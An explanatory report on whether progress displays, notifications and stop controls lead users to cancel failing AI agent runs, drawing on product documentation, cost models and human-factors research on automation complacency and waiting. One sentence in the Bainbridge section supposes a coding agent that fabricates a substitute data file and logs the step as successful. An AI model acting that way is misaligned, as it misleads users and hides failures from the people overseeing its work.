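# Do progress displays and notifications lead people to cancel long-running AI agents?

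## The displays, the notifications and the ways to stop a run

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, editing files, running commands or clicking through a website, and uses the results to choose its next action. Chatbots mostly answer within seconds, but agents can take much longer. Google's help page *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* (January 2026 version) gives 5 to 10 minutes as the usual time for a research report. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) puts long tasks at around 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes. OpenAI's July 9 launch post for ChatGPT Work, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), describes an agent that can work on a project for hours.

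OpenAI's August 2026 training material tells users of Work that they can follow along and steer, or come back when the result is ready. Watching takes time, but users who leave may return to find that the agent has spent forty minutes on the wrong question, and perhaps used up some of their usage allowance. Makers provide progress displays for people who watch and notifications for people who leave. Whether either feature leads users to cancel a failing run sooner depends a good deal on what it does.

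A *run* is one stretch of work by an agent, from the user's request until the agent finishes, asks something or is stopped by the user. An *unattended run* is one that nobody looks at between its start and its end. Most usage records instead count *turns*, each consisting of one user message and everything the agent does in response. A *session* is a series of turns on one piece of work. GitHub, the code-hosting company, uses "session" for a single execution of its cloud agent. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) warns that this corresponds to a turn in other studies, which matters when comparing the numbers.

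### What each display shows

The most common display is an *activity log*, a running text record of the agent's steps in a sidebar, panel or terminal. In research tools, the log tends to show little detail. Google's *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research* includes a picture of a job in progress that shows a button with the report's title, the words "Analyzing results..." and a message inviting the user to leave the chat. A user can learn little from this except that the job is still running.

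Coding agents stream far more. Richards and colleagues collected 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud agent from public repositories and counted an average of 45.6 tool calls (file edits, shell commands and the like) per session with a log. Their totals work out at roughly 120 log entries per session. GitHub's web interface abridges the log, and GitHub (2026) abridged it further in an update of March 19, 2026. Copilot, GitHub's agent, often hands part of a job to a subagent, for instance to study the existing code before changing it. The log now collapses the subagent's activity behind a short status line that opens with one click, which makes it slightly harder to spot when a subagent has misread the code. The same update added the output of the user's own setup steps to the log, which makes a broken environment easier to spot.

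A second kind of display is the *step list*. Zhou and colleagues tried tasks in nine agents that operate a computer and found three designs. Some agents, such as the general-purpose agent Manus, link each step to a screenshot that the user can open. Others, including the now discontinued ChatGPT agent, put the activity text inside the screenshot and provide a slider for moving back and forth. A few offer only playback of the screenshots, with no text. Research prototypes such as Microsoft's Magentic-UI also let the user pause the run or approve single steps. The fullest display is a *trace*, a complete record of the run that the user can inspect, including the plan, steps, stated reasons, tool results and screenshots. It usually remains available after the run, and some people read it only then.

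Another display is the *live view*, a picture of the browser or desktop that the agent is operating, updated as it works. In Claude Cowork, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, a browser opens in a panel beside the task, and Anthropic's help page of August 2026 describes Claude clicking, typing and filling in forms "while you watch". A live view shows only the current screen, so someone who glances over in minute twelve might see an ordinary web page and have no way of knowing that the agent picked the wrong account in minute four.

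All of these displays work only if the user looks at them. According to an OpenAI entry of May 29, 2026, users can check on and steer work on a Windows machine from the ChatGPT mobile app, but they still have to decide to look. A *notification*, by contrast, is a message sent to a user who is not looking. For ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, OpenAI offered push messages, email or both as of August 2026, and desktop notifications also required the browser's permission.

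The more serious limit is that most of these messages arrive when the run is over, too late to cancel it. Those that arrive mid-run are requests for a password, an answer or a permission. Zhou and colleagues likewise criticize the agents they reviewed for pausing only when they cannot proceed, never to check whether their work so far is right. So if an agent is making a mistake but can still proceed, the user gets no message while there is time to cancel. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for September 3, 2026 describe the nearest thing to an exception, which is extra monitoring of the model GPT-6 Astra for cases where an agent may have misread its instructions. If the monitor flags a case, it may pause or stop the conversation and let the user decide how to go on.

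### Four runs from start to finish

In ChatGPT's deep research tool, the user describes the report they want, and ChatGPT drafts a research plan that the user can edit. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, as it stood on November 27, 2026, the user can then follow progress in real time and interrupt at any point to narrow the focus or change the sources. The finished report includes citations and a history of the research activity. A redesign that MacRumors (2026) covered on February 11 added both progress tracking and the ability to change direction mid-run. For long-running queries generally, TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* describes an "Update" button in the sidebar that lets the user add context without restarting. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention notifications, describes interruption only as a way to improve a run, and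 doesn't explain how to abandon one.

Google gives users of the equivalent tool in Gemini nearly the opposite advice, telling them how to leave a run unattended rather than how to supervise it. They can also edit a plan before the run starts, but Google then suggests leaving the chat and says they can turn off the computer. When the report is ready, a notice appears beside the conversation in the web app or on the phone's screen in the mobile app. Google's help page describes no stop control.

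**GitHub Copilot's cloud coding agent** works in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers and delivers its result as a pull request, a proposed set of changes for others to review. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* (undated; version of November 22, 2026) describes a session log that shows the agent's reasoning, the tools and tokens it has used, and the time elapsed. The user can redirect the agent by typing a message below the log, which Copilot acts on once the current tool call has finished. Clicking "Stop session" in the log viewer ends the session.

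The button's location matters because many users start elsewhere. Richards and colleagues found that 29.5% of sessions began with a comment on a pull request and 18.0% with an issue (a bug report or feature request) being assigned, compared with 15.9% that began with a prompt in GitHub's web interface. A failed automated workflow started another 1.9%. A developer who mentions Copilot in a comment is looking at the comment thread and has to find the log before they can see anything in it. GitHub's page doesn't mention a notification either. Someone who has moved on to other work would most naturally learn that the run has ended from the new or updated pull request.

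Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in the terminal window where the developer types, so the display is in front of the user when a run starts. Anthropic's keyboard reference includes a command that switches the transcript to showing everything, which suggests that the normal view is shortened. According to Anthropic's cheatsheet of September 5, 2026, pressing Escape once interrupts Claude mid-response so that the user can type again, and pressing it twice opens a menu for rolling the session back to an earlier point.

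Reaching a user who has switched to another window is harder. A terminal can sound a bell, but Anthropic notes that the setup routine Claude Code offers on first launch turns the bell off in Apple's Terminal, except in screen-reader mode. Permission requests would also bring people back, but the default has been moving towards fewer of them. *Auto-approve* means any setting that lets an agent act without asking permission for each action. According to Anthropic's cheatsheet, users in May 2026 had to start the program with a special flag to reach a mode called "auto". By September, that mode came first in the ordinary cycle of modes.

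**ChatGPT Work (general-purpose agent).** This class of agent has changed the most. ChatGPT agent is gone, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (September 5, 2026 version) directs readers to ChatGPT Work. Users of the old product could watch a virtual browser and take it over, and a "watch mode" required them to supervise the agent on certain sites. ChatGPT Work's agent has its own browser on a remote computer, and OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* (November 28, 2026 version) says the task continues after users close the laptop or switch off the phone. Progress appears in the conversation. The agent pauses for missing information, sign-ins, and actions such as payments or bookings, and the user can ask for a link to control the remote browser manually. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that, in an August test, the agent requested a takeover but the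 frozen interface made it impossible.

OpenAI advises users of the cloud browser to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site or uses incorrect information. This is sensible advice, but users can follow it only if they are watching. OpenAI has a separate browser in its desktop app for people who want to watch and annotate the page, while the cloud browser is for tasks they leave running.

### Interrupting, redirecting, cancelling

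People use "stopping" to mean several things. In an *interruption*, the user stops the agent before it finishes its turn. The interruption is a *redirection* if the user then gives new instructions and the work continues, and a *cancellation* if the run ends for good. The Escape key in Claude Code is used for both, so a record of the keypress alone doesn't show which one happened. Users can also redirect an agent without interrupting it, as in Copilot, which accepts new instructions while it works. A message that corrects or rejects the work, or reports a failure, after the turn has ended is *pushback* rather than an interruption or a redirection.

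The cost of cancelling a run depends on how the maker charges. Two companies, Manus and Moonshot AI (the Chinese company behind the assistant Kimi), have published rules on this. Manus's rules are in a help page from May 2026, and Moonshot AI's are in Kimi's *Credit Deduction After Manually Stopping a Task*, as of July 10, 2026.

| Product | What uses up the allowance | What happens on a stop |
|---|---|---|
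| ChatGPT deep research (in Chat) | One task from the plan's allowance | OpenAI states no rule for a run stopped halfway |
| Copilot cloud agent | AI credits, including some for every steering message | GitHub keeps the commits already pushed and mentions no refund |
| Claude Code | The model's processing, under a plan or by the token | Anthropic provides the rollback menu; tokens already processed are presumably spent |
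| ChatGPT Work | The amount of work the task requires | OpenAI does not describe what becomes of half-finished work |
| Manus | Model tokens, virtual machines and outside services, while the task is active | Manus promises a full refund for technical failures on its own side |
| Kimi Deep Research | Computing resources reserved at the start | Kimi deducts credits anyway |

So a Kimi user who cancels a bad run early saves time and perhaps nothing else. The old ChatGPT agent was similar. Every new request counted against a monthly limit of 40 on the Plus plan, but answers to the agent's questions did not, so rescuing a poor run used less of the limit than starting again. Metered products reward early cancellation, at least in principle, because a cancelled run stops using the allowance. OpenAI now uses both systems for deep research, which since September 9, 2026 has also been available inside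 Work, where it draws on the metered allowance. But the allowance can only encourage people to cancel if they can see how much is left. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, one user of Work complains that the remaining allowance is shown in Settings, out of sight while a task is using it.

What happens to partial work is less clear. Commits that Copilot has pushed survive the stop, but everything else in its temporary environment is probably lost. Cancelling an agent does not undo actions it has already taken in the outside world, such as sending a form.

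### From a display to a cancellation

A *well-founded cancellation* ends a run that would not have produced a usable result. Ending one that would have is a *mistaken cancellation*. For a display to cause the first kind, four things have to happen while the run is still going:

1. The user looks.
2. The display shows the fault.
3. The user recognises it as a fault.
4. The user stops the run.

Since each step depends on the ones before it, the chance that a failing run ends this way is a product of conditional probabilities:

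P(cancelled because of the display) = P(look) × P(shown, given a look) × P(recognised, given shown) × P(stopped, given recognised)

As an illustration, if each of the four steps succeeded 70% of the time, the display would lead users to cancel 24% of failing runs, because the probabilities multiply. A notification that brought every user back in time would raise this to only 34%, because the other three steps would still each succeed 70% of the time.

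The products above fail at different steps. Gemini invites users to leave, which hinders step 1, and a collapsed subagent log hinders step 2. Step 3 is hard when the fault looks like normal work, such as when the agent uses a plausible website that is the wrong source. A frozen takeover screen, or a charge that applies even if the user cancels, hinders step 4. An easy redirect button also makes cancelling less likely, though the user may well be better off redirecting the run.

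Step 3 can also go wrong in the other direction, when the display leads someone to cancel a run that is working. Kimi's *Deep Research is stuck or not returning results?*, from June 2026, explains that a task may still be running after the page stops updating, and tells users to refresh the page and not press stop. Kimi's runs take 10 to 25 minutes, and anyone who sees no change for that long can reasonably suspect a fault. If they cancel, they lose a good report and still pay for it.

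Two problems make these effects hard to measure. Cancelling a run prevents anyone from seeing how it would have ended, so somebody has to judge or reconstruct whether the cancellation was justified. People also cancel for reasons unrelated to the display. GitHub's page says users might press "Stop session" because the task no longer needs doing or because they want to start over with a new prompt, and they could decide either without reading the log.

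## When looking and cancelling are worth the cost

Even a display that shows every fault may not be worth checking. Checking takes attention from something else, and it helps only if the run has already gone wrong, the fault is visible, and enough of the run remains for cancelling to be worthwhile. It can also lead people to cancel a run they should have let continue.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. On that view, a look has a *hit rate*, the share of failing runs it leads the user to cancel, and a *false-alarm rate*, the share of good runs it leads them to cancel. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for deciding how long a supervisor should wait between looks at a process. The procedure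 calculates the value of a piece of information before anyone gathers it, which is also a sensible way to decide whether to check on an agent.

### One look at an hour-long run

Suppose a run takes 60 minutes and has a 20% chance of failing by minute 10. (All numbers in this example are illustrative.) The user looks once, at minute 15, which takes 2 minutes of attention. By looking, the user catches half of failing runs but also cancels 10% of good ones, which they then restart from scratch.

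Cancelling a failing run at minute 15 saves the 45 minutes it still had to go. Cancelling a good one costs 15 minutes, because the new run has to repeat the work. The expected saving is:

0.2 × 0.5 × 45 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 15 = 4.5 − 1.2 = 3.3 run-minutes

Looking is therefore worthwhile if a run-minute is worth more than about 0.6 of an attention-minute (2 ÷ 3.3). Someone who can do nothing until the report arrives loses roughly a minute of their own for each minute the agent wastes, so looking is worthwhile for them. Someone who has other work and needs the report tomorrow loses very little, and looking takes more of their time because they have to interrupt that work. If switching there and back brings the total to 10 minutes, a run-minute has to be worth about 3 attention-minutes before looking is worthwhile.

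If someone looks at a run of length T at minute t, the expected saving is p × h × (T − t) − (1 − p) × f × t, where p is the chance that the run is failing, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected saving, in run-minutes | Attention-minutes a run-minute must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 0.6 |
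| Half of all runs fail | 10.5 | 0.2 |
| 10% of runs fail | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 5% of runs fail | −0.3 | The look never pays |
| The look catches only 20% of failures | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| The user looks at minute 30 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| The user looks at minute 45 | −2.1 | The look never pays |
| The run takes 12 minutes and the user looks at minute 3 | 0.7 | 3.0 |

With these hit and false-alarm rates, looking wastes run time if fewer than about 6% of runs fail or if the user looks after minute 33, even without counting the user's attention. Leaving the run unattended is the reasonable choice in those cases, and usually for short runs too. *BAGEN* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that stop themselves when they predict failure. Across models, stopping early saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, but saved almost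 nothing on a search benchmark with short runs.

The negative rows assume that the user acts on weak evidence. Cancelling is worthwhile if the probability that the run is failing is above t/T, the share of the run already completed, which is 25% at minute 15. A more careful user would cancel only above that threshold. In the example, the user cancels 18 runs in every 100, and 10 of those 18 (56%) are failing, so the evidence is good enough. Of the 82 runs the user leaves alone, another 10 are failing.

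Most looks therefore change nothing. Out of 100 looks, ten save 45 minutes each, eight waste 15 minutes each, and the other 82 take 2 minutes of attention each. A user who tried this for a week could easily conclude that looking is pointless.

### What software monitors add to the estimate

Results from software that monitors coding agents and stops runs that seem likely to fail give some idea of realistic numbers. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read an agent's three most recent steps at regular intervals. Between 23% and 50% of runs failed in their four test settings, so the 20% in the example is a little low for benchmark coding tasks. In one setting, their monitor stopped eight failing runs with a median of 64.5% of the cost still to come, compared with 75% in the example. Three of those runs accounted for about two-thirds of the savings.

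Under their break-even rule, monitoring lowers the cost per solved task only if the share of running cost it saves exceeds the cost of monitoring (as a share of running cost) plus the share of successful runs lost. Claude Opus 5 told failing runs from good ones better than any other monitor in the study. It saved 16.0% of the running cost, but its checks added 44.9% and it stopped 4.3% of the good runs, so the cost per solved task rose 34.7%. The small model, watching a different agent, caught only 5% of failures but still cut the cost per solved task by 4.5%, because it cost very little and stopped only 1% of good runs.

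Watching a live view takes a lot of attention for the run time it saves. In the worked example, someone who watched the first 10 minutes and caught every failure with no false alarms would save 10 minutes of run time for 10 minutes of attention. The single glance at minute 15 saves more run time per minute of attention, even though it can be wrong.

Cancelling a run earlier saves more of it, but the user may have less evidence to judge it by. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predicted failure from a model's internal activity after the first round of interaction, substantially earlier than methods that rely on observable behaviour. Some runs are probably lost before the user can see any sign of it on the screen.

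A mistaken cancellation can also waste more than the repeated minutes, because the new run may fail. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that caught 45.5% of one agent's failing runs when set to stop about 10% of the good ones. These rates are close to those in the worked example, although the monitor checked repeatedly. Failed runs tend to be longer, and a rule based only on length caught 29.9%. Of the wrongly stopped runs, 36.4% failed when restarted from scratch. If each of those failures requires one more hour-long run, the saving in the worked example falls from 3.3 to about 1.6 run-minutes, and a run-minute has to be worth 1.3 attention-minutes for looking to be worthwhile. Offering the new runs the old runs' edits reduced the failure rate to 15.2%, so products that keep partial work make cancelling less risky.

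Whether a look is worthwhile also depends on what else needs the user's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model one person who answers questions from several agents. They assign separate penalties to each period of delay, to notifying the person and to the answer, so a notification adds a penalty even if the person never responds. They prove that no policy that considers each task separately is optimal, because time spent on one agent delays the others. Their model covers only questions from agents, but a user who looks at an agent's progress uses the same attention.

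People may not follow such calculations even when they know the price of each look. In an experiment reported in *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972), participants paid for every sample of a process and tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when those were optimal. This suggests that people look too often, though reliable machines can also make them complacent.

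### Minutes already spent

Cancelling a 60-minute run at minute 50, when it has plainly failed, can save only the last 10 minutes. The first 50 should not count, because they are gone whether or not the user cancels. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* likewise leaves costs already incurred out of its objective. The 15 minutes in the worked example are consistent with this rule. They count only if the run is good, because a new run would then have to spend time repeating useful work.

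The *sunk-cost effect* is people's tendency to continue with something because they have already put money, effort or time into it. *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* distinguishes choices between two options when one is already paid for from "progress decisions" about whether to continue on a chosen path. Deciding whether to cancel an agent's run is a progress decision.

The closest experiment to waiting for an agent is *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* (Kazinka, MacDonald and Redish, 2021), which gave people half an hour to collect four-second video clips. Each clip required a wait of 2 to 30 seconds, and participants could quit while a download bar counted down. Among those who otherwise preferred shorter waits, people who had already waited longer were more likely to stay, even with the same time remaining. The effect disappeared in another version,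 in which participants also had to click a button each time it changed colour, every 7 to 10 seconds.

If this carries over to agents, a user who has watched a progress display for 40 minutes would be more reluctant to cancel than one who comes back from other work and sees the same evidence. That is far from certain, since the waits lasted seconds and the reward was a clip of kittens or a bike accident. Some of the effect may also be due to selection, because people who were still waiting after 20 seconds probably wanted the clip more than those who had quit.

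Time spent seems to make people reluctant to quit only after they have committed to an offer. In earlier studies with the same task, time spent considering an offer had no such effect, and *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* reports a similar pattern in rats. So the minutes a user spends editing a research plan may discourage cancelling less than the minutes they spend watching it run.

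The evidence is less clear on whether time already spent influences people as strongly as money. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated three older studies with 821 Americans. One replication supported the original finding that time has the weaker effect, while another found sunk-cost effects for both. They found no support for the idea that accounting for time as if it were money strengthens the effect.

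The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that apparent sunk-cost behaviour is often not a mistake, and agents are a good example. In the worked example, cancelling at minute 15 makes sense if the user is at least 25% sure the run will fail, but by minute 45 they need to be at least 75% sure. It can therefore be rational to cancel less readily late in a run. There would be clear evidence of the sunk-cost fallacy only if users let a run finish when they knew it had failed and had no use for its partial results.

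### Checks that the system schedules

Zhou and colleagues ask when an agent should stop for a check, instead of leaving the user to decide when to look. They began with a study of eight people, who used three agents for five tasks, such as filling a grocery cart and booking a hotel. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the end result of the others, thinking aloud as they worked.

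Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Six said that being able to take control at any time still left them unsure when to check. When they did check, they mostly followed the same pattern:

1. **Confirmation:** they compared the final screen with what they had wanted.
2. **Diagnosis:** if it was wrong, they skimmed the history, then read it from the beginning until they found the faulty step.
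3. **Correction:** they told the agent how to fix it.
4. **Redo:** they waited while the agent repeated the work from that step.

Participants reached confirmation in all 40 trials, diagnosis in 35 and correction in 33. In five trials, they failed to identify an error. Three of these were in the cooking game Overcooked, where they noticed an unexpected result but expected the agent to correct itself. In two other trials, participants found small errors but preferred to download the file and fix them themselves. The most common agent error was a mismatch between the activity log and the screen, which someone reading only the log would have missed. In one example, the log entry was "click July 4th" but the screenshot beside it showed July 9 selected.

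The model uses this pattern to place checks where they minimise the expected time to a correct result. It assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, that users don't know the task well enough to skip ahead when looking for an error, that one wrong step makes all later ones wrong, and that verifying a step clears everything before it. If the user has verified step i and the next check is at step j, the expected time to finish is:

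T(i, j) = C(j) + P(i, j) × T\*(j) + Σ F(m) × [D(m) + K(m) + R(m, j) + T\*(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j, and the terms are:

- C(j): the time to confirm the result at step j.
- P(i, j): the probability that every step after i, up to and including j, is correct, which is the product of their success rates.
- F(m): the probability that step m is the first wrong one.
- D(m), K(m) and R(m, j): the time to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m, to explain the correction, and for the agent to redo steps m to j.
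- T\*(x): the shortest expected time to finish from step x, given the best choice of next check.

An algorithm works out when to check by starting from the last step, which always has a check, and working backwards. In one five-step example, the steps succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time, and each confirmation, inspection and repeated step takes one unit of time. A user who has verified step 1 should then check at steps 2, 3 and 5.

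How often to check depends heavily on the agent's reliability. For a simulated 16-step task, the model's recommended schedule has a check after almost every step if each step succeeds 70% of the time or less. At 99%, it has a single check at the end, even though about 15% of such runs would contain an error (1 − 0.99¹⁶). In simulations, randomly placed checks at the best frequency performed nearly as well as the model's schedule, so the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact position.

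### The test with 48 participants

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. The 48 participants, from a university community, supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played Overcooked. Each task had 8 to 16 steps. Each person tried both kinds of checking in all three tasks, with an error planted at the same position each time. They also did one trial without an error.

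Tasks took 13.54% less time on average with intermediate checks (228.86 seconds) than with a check at the end (264.70 seconds). With intermediate checks, participants spent more time confirming but less time diagnosing and redoing work. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones. This fits the worked example, where looking is worth less later in the run. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred intermediate checks, and seven preferred a check at the end.

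The 13.54% is probably too high for most real runs, because every trial in the comparison contained an error, and an extra check only adds time when there is no error to find. The measure also counts a second of waiting for the agent the same as a second of checking its work, which makes sense only if the user would have sat and waited rather than left. The agent was working for about 78% of the average completion time.

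The experiment did not test whether a progress display would lead people to look, because the system decided when participants checked. Between checks, they saw only a loading spinner and the words "Agent is working". It also did not measure cancellation, because marking a step as wrong redirected the agent to redo the work from that point.

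## Earlier experiments on watching machines, waiting and alerts

Users of ordinary products have to decide for themselves when to check on an agent. Psychologists have long studied similar decisions by watching people supervise automatic machinery, wait for slow programs and respond to alarms of varying quality. None of these experiments involved an AI agent, so how well the results apply depends on how similar the situations are.

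### Watching a machine that usually works

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves operators to monitor the system and take over when it goes wrong, and that people are badly suited to monitoring. The paper discusses industrial plants and cockpits and has no experiment of its own. Citing Mackworth's 1950 research on *vigilance* (sustained watching for rare events), Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge also wrote that operators stop monitoring effectively once a system has worked acceptably for a long time.

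Bainbridge did not expect better displays to solve this. A screen can show operators what the readings ought to be, but they will not watch it if the computer is very unlikely to fail. Some plants made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone scrolling through an AI agent's activity log does not even have to write anything down.

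The half-hour limit may matter little for agents, because many runs are shorter than that and new lines keep appearing in the log, though hardly any of those lines are important. Bainbridge's other points apply better to agents. Someone monitoring a system has to know what correct behaviour looks like, and people often give a research question to an agent because they don't know the subject. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the problem is out of control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A coding agent that couldn't find a data file and made up a substitute would hide its failure in a similar way, because its log would show a successful step.

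Agent users have one advantage over Bainbridge's operators: they can stop most runs with one click. A pilot cannot switch off an aircraft in the air and has to stabilise it, which takes skills that fade without practice. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog commentary, applies Bainbridge's paper to office work in which agents do the job and a person monitors them.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether consistent reliability makes people worse at catching a machine's failures. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for faults. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a more detailed account of an experiment with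 the same design and 24 participants.

Participants in the 1992 experiment had four gauges on the screen. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a pointer drifted away from its normal position. Usually the software detected the fault, turned on a red warning light and corrected the pointer within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The experimenters told everyone that the software was not completely reliable.

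For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant, catching 14 of the 16 faults in each block for half of the people and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For another group, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. The groups did about equally well in the first block, but in every later block the alternating group caught significantly more of the faults the software missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the software off without warning. The constant group improved but never caught up. In the 1993 experiments, the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes.

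Whether the constant software missed two faults per block or seven made no significant difference. The researchers attribute this to people forming a fixed view of a machine early on and then not revising it. If they are right, people using a mediocre agent that fails at a steady rate could get into the same habit of not looking as people using an excellent one.

When participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments had nothing to do except monitor, they detected failures very efficiently at every level of automation reliability. Complacency depended on their having other work to do, which is also the main reason to use an agent.

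Another experiment in the 1992 report measured how many software errors people notice while busy. Participants did two tasks by hand while software did a third and occasionally made small errors, such as reacting late. They later reported half of the errors when the software was steering, 40% when it was watching the gauges and 25% when it was managing the fuel. Only six people supervised each task, so these percentages are rough.

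Agent users may be better at catching mistakes than people in a simulator. A fault on the gauges disappeared after ten seconds, but an agent's mistake stays in the activity log for anyone who looks later. The simulator also corrected missed faults automatically, so participants may never have known about them. A user who misses an agent's mistake will often discover it in the result and watch the next run more closely. However, most agent mistakes are harder to recognise than a pointer away from its normal position. Experience may not help much. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, reports complacency in experts as well as novices and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

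### Waiting with a progress indicator

Someone looking at a progress display is often just waiting, and designers have mostly tried to make waiting more pleasant. *Using Percent-Done Progress Indicators to Enhance User Interfaces* (Myers, 1985) studied bars and dials that fill up as a program works. Each of 48 people used two versions of a simplified transport management system. For half of them, only one version had a progress indicator. The other half compared constant with variable response times. After using each version, they rated it on ten scales from 1 to 9, such as "anxious" to "relaxed".

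Versions with an indicator scored significantly higher, and 86.1% of participants said they liked the indicators. But the size of the difference depended heavily on which version participants used first. In one group of six, the average rating fell from 6.25 to 4.32 when the indicator disappeared. In a group that had the indicator second, the rating rose only from 5.92 to 6.07. Participants tended to prefer whichever version they had used first, which widens the gap when the indicator comes first and narrows it when the indicator comes second.

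Myers also describes two practical uses. A bar that stops moving may mean the program has crashed, and a bar that keeps moving lets experienced users estimate when it will finish and plan other work. The first use could give users a good reason to cancel, while the second helps them step away while the program runs. Neither helps the user judge whether the work is right, which was rarely a concern in 1985. A file transfer that reaches 100% has nearly always transferred the file, but an agent can complete every step of its plan and still deliver a careful report on the wrong question.

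Showing a percentage also requires knowing how much work there is. An agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last, so there is often no reliable estimate of the total, and developers mostly show a stream of activity instead. The stream keeps moving even when the agent is repeating steps without making progress, so it is harder to tell that a run is stuck than it would be with a percent-done bar.

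Myers measured how much people liked the indicators. *The impact of progress indicators on task completion* is more relevant to cancellation because it measured quitting, in two experiments with online questionnaires. In the first, the indicator advanced at different speeds, and more people abandoned the questionnaire when it showed slow progress early on. So a progress display can make people stop, at least when they are doing the work themselves and the display shows how much is left.

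If agent users react the same way, they will cancel runs that seem slow, which overlap only partly with runs that are failing. Wang, Lyu and colleagues found that failed runs tend to be longer, but a slow start might only mean that the agent is reading carefully before it changes anything.

Designers can also change how slow a wait feels. In *Faster Progress Bars*, Harrison, Yeo and Hudson (2010) compared progress bar styles to find which made a process seem shorter than the usual solid-colour bar did. In an experiment in *Information Technology Progress Indicators*, participants felt better about a stalled progress bar when a message explained the stall. Both techniques make sense for a file download. With an agent, however, a run that takes too long and a display that stops moving are two of the few signs of trouble a non-expert can read, and these techniques could weaken them.

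### Visible effort and patience

An activity log shows the work being done, which a plain progress bar cannot do. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) found that this alone makes people value a service more. In the first of five experiments, 266 people searched for the same flights on a simulated travel website and got identical results. One group got them instantly, and everyone else waited between 10 and 60 seconds. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar. Others also saw a changing list of the airline and travel sites that the service was supposedly searching, with fares appearing as it "found" them. On a seven-point scale of perceived value, people who saw the search gave the service 5.36 on average, against 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

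The second experiment tested willingness to wait. Each of 118 people used two travel sites, one instant and one slow, and then chose between them. Both sites again returned the same search results, so there was no practical reason to choose the slow one.

| What people saw while waiting | Chose the slow site after a 30-second wait | Chose the slow site after a 60-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Progress bar and visible search | 62% | 63% |
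| Progress bar only | 42% | 23% |

With only a bar, doubling the wait cut the slow site's share by almost half. With the search visible, it made no difference.

The third experiment, with 143 participants, tested whether the effect arises because the list informs people that the site searches many others. Some participants saw a list of about 100 sites before a 30-second wait with only a progress bar. They believed that the service had searched about 53 sites, compared with 28 among people who watched the search, but they valued it less (4.49 against 5.13). Those who saw only a bar gave it 3.82. Buell and Norton's statistical analysis suggests that people who watched the search rated the service higher because they thought it had put in more effort and so felt more appreciative. In the fourth experiment, ratings did not differ significantly between a site that searched 3 others and one that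 searched 36.

Activity logs may therefore not lead to better cancellations. A failing run can look as busy as a good one, so if visible effort has the same effect on agent users, watching the log would make them more patient with a run whether or not it was going well. The log would help with the first of the four steps to a cancellation, looking at the run, but hinder the last, stopping a run recognised as failing. Suppose again that each step succeeds 70% of the time, so that 24% of failing runs are cancelled. If an engaging log raised the chance of looking to 85% but lowered the chance of stopping a recognised failure to 50%, the share cancelled would fall to 21%.

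Those percentages are invented, and the experiments leave the size of the effect very uncertain. Buell and Norton measured ratings and choices between services, not whether people gave up partway through a wait. Their longest wait was one minute, and on the travel site the benefit of showing the work had begun to decline after 30 seconds. Minute 40 of a coding run is far outside that range. Kazinka and colleagues let participants quit partway through a download, but the waits lasted half a minute at most.

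Showing people the work a service is doing can also lower their ratings of it when the result is poor. In the fifth experiment, 280 people used a simulated dating site that presented a "perfect match" with an attractive, average or unattractive photograph. After 15 seconds of visible searching, people who got an unattractive match rated the service 2.47, compared with 3.23 for those who had seen only a progress bar. After 30 seconds, the ratings were 2.10 and 2.58.

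For an agent run, that reaction would normally come when the user reads the finished report, too late to cancel. It might come sooner if the display showed intermediate results instead of only activity. A user who reads a weak first draft at minute 15 could be disappointed early enough to cancel and save the remaining 45 minutes. Buell and Norton didn't test intermediate results, so this is a guess, but a product team could check it fairly easily.

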